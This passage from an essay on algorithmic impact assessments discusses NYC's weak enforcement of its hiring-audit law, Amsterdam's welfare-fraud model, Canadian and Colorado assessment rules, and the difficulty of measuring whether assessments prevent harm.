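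All 32 companies had already published an audit, so even a perfect review of them would have missed every employer that published nothing. The city relied on complaints to find those employers and received only two (Hoodline, 2026). The department believed there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But when the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline as a test, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence about compliance, especially since applicants cannot complain about a tool unless they know it rejected them.

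The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff and examine audits more closely. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. Without those two measures, the city would mostly get better at supervising employers that already publish audits.

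Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division for complex investigations, with algorithmic decisions among its priorities. The city still lacks a complete inventory of the AI tools its own agencies use, according to a follow-up audit described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

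### The main objections

#### The assessor judges its own project

Selbst expects companies to resist changes that cost them money, and to turn assessments from open inquiries into routines that protect the company. There is some support for this in New York, where employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and most have evidently decided that they have nothing to publish.

He still favours assessments, partly because they leave a record. Amsterdam also shows that an organisation can reach a negative conclusion about its own project. The city had set measurable aims before the trial, shared its code and results with critical journalists, and left the decision to someone outside the project team. A benefits agency could do all of this without a law requiring it. If an organisation refuses, the objection still applies, and only an outsider with the power to demand evidence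 can answer it.

#### The organisation decides which impacts count

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that an "impact" is a stand-in that somebody has chosen to measure, and that it can be far from the harm people suffer. In Amsterdam, the city measured the share of people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, but the Participation Council was worried about being scored at all, so no improvement in that figure could have satisfied it.

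Every inquiry has to choose what to measure, and vague worries are hard to act on, but this doesn't settle who should choose. In *Assembling Accountability* (2021), Moss and colleagues argue that the people affected should help to define impacts, and that an assessment creates accountability only if an outside body can judge the organisation and demand changes. Letting others run their own tests also helps. Nobody at the city had thought to look at parents, and the journalists found that gap because the city agreed to run their code.

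The choice of which impacts to assess also affects which alternatives seem relevant. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A list of possible harms from Smart Check, the city's model for flagging welfare applications to investigate, would not have led to that question.

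#### People fill in the forms without thinking

Officials under pressure can copy an old answer and choose the mildest option. Parts of the Canadian employment insurance form read as if this had happened, and New York's officials missed most of the potential problems in documents they had supposedly reviewed.

Defenders of assessments can reply that publishing them lets outsiders catch careless answers. Immigration lawyers criticised Canada's assessments but also learned from them. This works only if someone reads the assessments, though, and half of Canada's AIAs concern systems outside immigration, where there may be no specialist lawyers interested in studying them. A regulator could do more by checking a few assessments at random, with interviews and a demonstration of the system, than by adding another page of questions to every assessment.

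#### The cost falls on small firms

Opponents of Colorado's 2024 AI law made this argument prominently. The law required assessments, but the state repealed that requirement before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed the law with reservations, warning that it would create a complex compliance regime for companies that develop or use AI.

Small firms spend more staff time per user on an assessment than large firms do, because much of the work is the same for any number of users. If five people attend three meetings of three hours each, the firm spends 45 hours of staff time. That is 54 minutes per applicant for a firm that screens 50 job applicants a year, and about three seconds per applicant for one that screens 50,000. A large firm also has lawyers who already understand the form's questions.

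An applicant is no better off being wrongly rejected by a small firm than by a large one. Colorado's law had already excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees, and providers could have done much of the remaining assessment work once for all their customers. Company size is also a poor guide to harm, since a company with 20 employees can sell a model that scores every benefit claim in a country. It would make more sense to base the duty to assess on how many people a system affects and how badly, with a short form for lower-impact systems.

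Neither side has good figures. Amsterdam's €535,000 covers building and testing the model as well as assessing it, so it doesn't show what an assessment alone costs. A fair estimate would also have to count the harm caused by mistakes. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the government used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The scandal pushed families into debt and brought down the government. Nobody knows whether an impact assessment would have prevented it.

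### Why a comparison group is hard to find

A lack of evidence that assessments prevent harm is different from evidence that they fail. A researcher could show failure by comparing 20 agencies that assessed their fraud models with 20 similar agencies that did not, and finding the same rate of wrongful suspensions in both groups. But agencies that never assessed a model have probably never counted its wrongful suspensions either, since those figures often exist only because of an assessment.

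The closest thing to evidence that assessments fail comes from New York, but the failure there was in disclosure. Companies published few audits because the duty had vague coverage and little enforcement. We can't infer from this whether companies hire more fairly after a serious audit.

Comparing assessed systems with unassessed ones makes voluntary assessments look more effective than they are, because careful organisations are more likely to do them. If a government requires assessments only for its most dangerous systems, the assessed systems may do more harm than the others even if every assessment helps. If it requires them for all systems, there are no unassessed systems to compare them with.

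Published assessments may also omit the process's greatest successes. If a department abandons a bad idea after its first AIA, the system never reaches production, so the department has no final version to publish. A study of published assessments alone would therefore miss the projects that the process stopped.

Where rules impose stricter duties above a set score, researchers could test the effect of those duties by comparing projects just above and just below it. In Canada, for example, a project that scores 51% faces stricter duties than one that scores 49%, although the two may be almost equally risky. The comparison would be difficult because there were only 22 published assessments in 2024, hardly any of which would have been close enough to the threshold, and because departments near it can change an answer or add a safeguard to avoid the stricter duties. It also wouldn't show whether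 the assessments themselves work, since projects on both sides would have completed one.

A government could instead assign full impact assessments at random. If it planned 40 similar systems, it could require the usual checks for all of them and add a full assessment with an independent reviewer for 20. It would then record which designs changed before launch and how many people each system wrongly affected in its first year. A trial this small might not give a clear answer. If eight of the assessed systems changed and four of the others did, chance could easily explain the difference, so several governments would have to run the same trial and combine their results.
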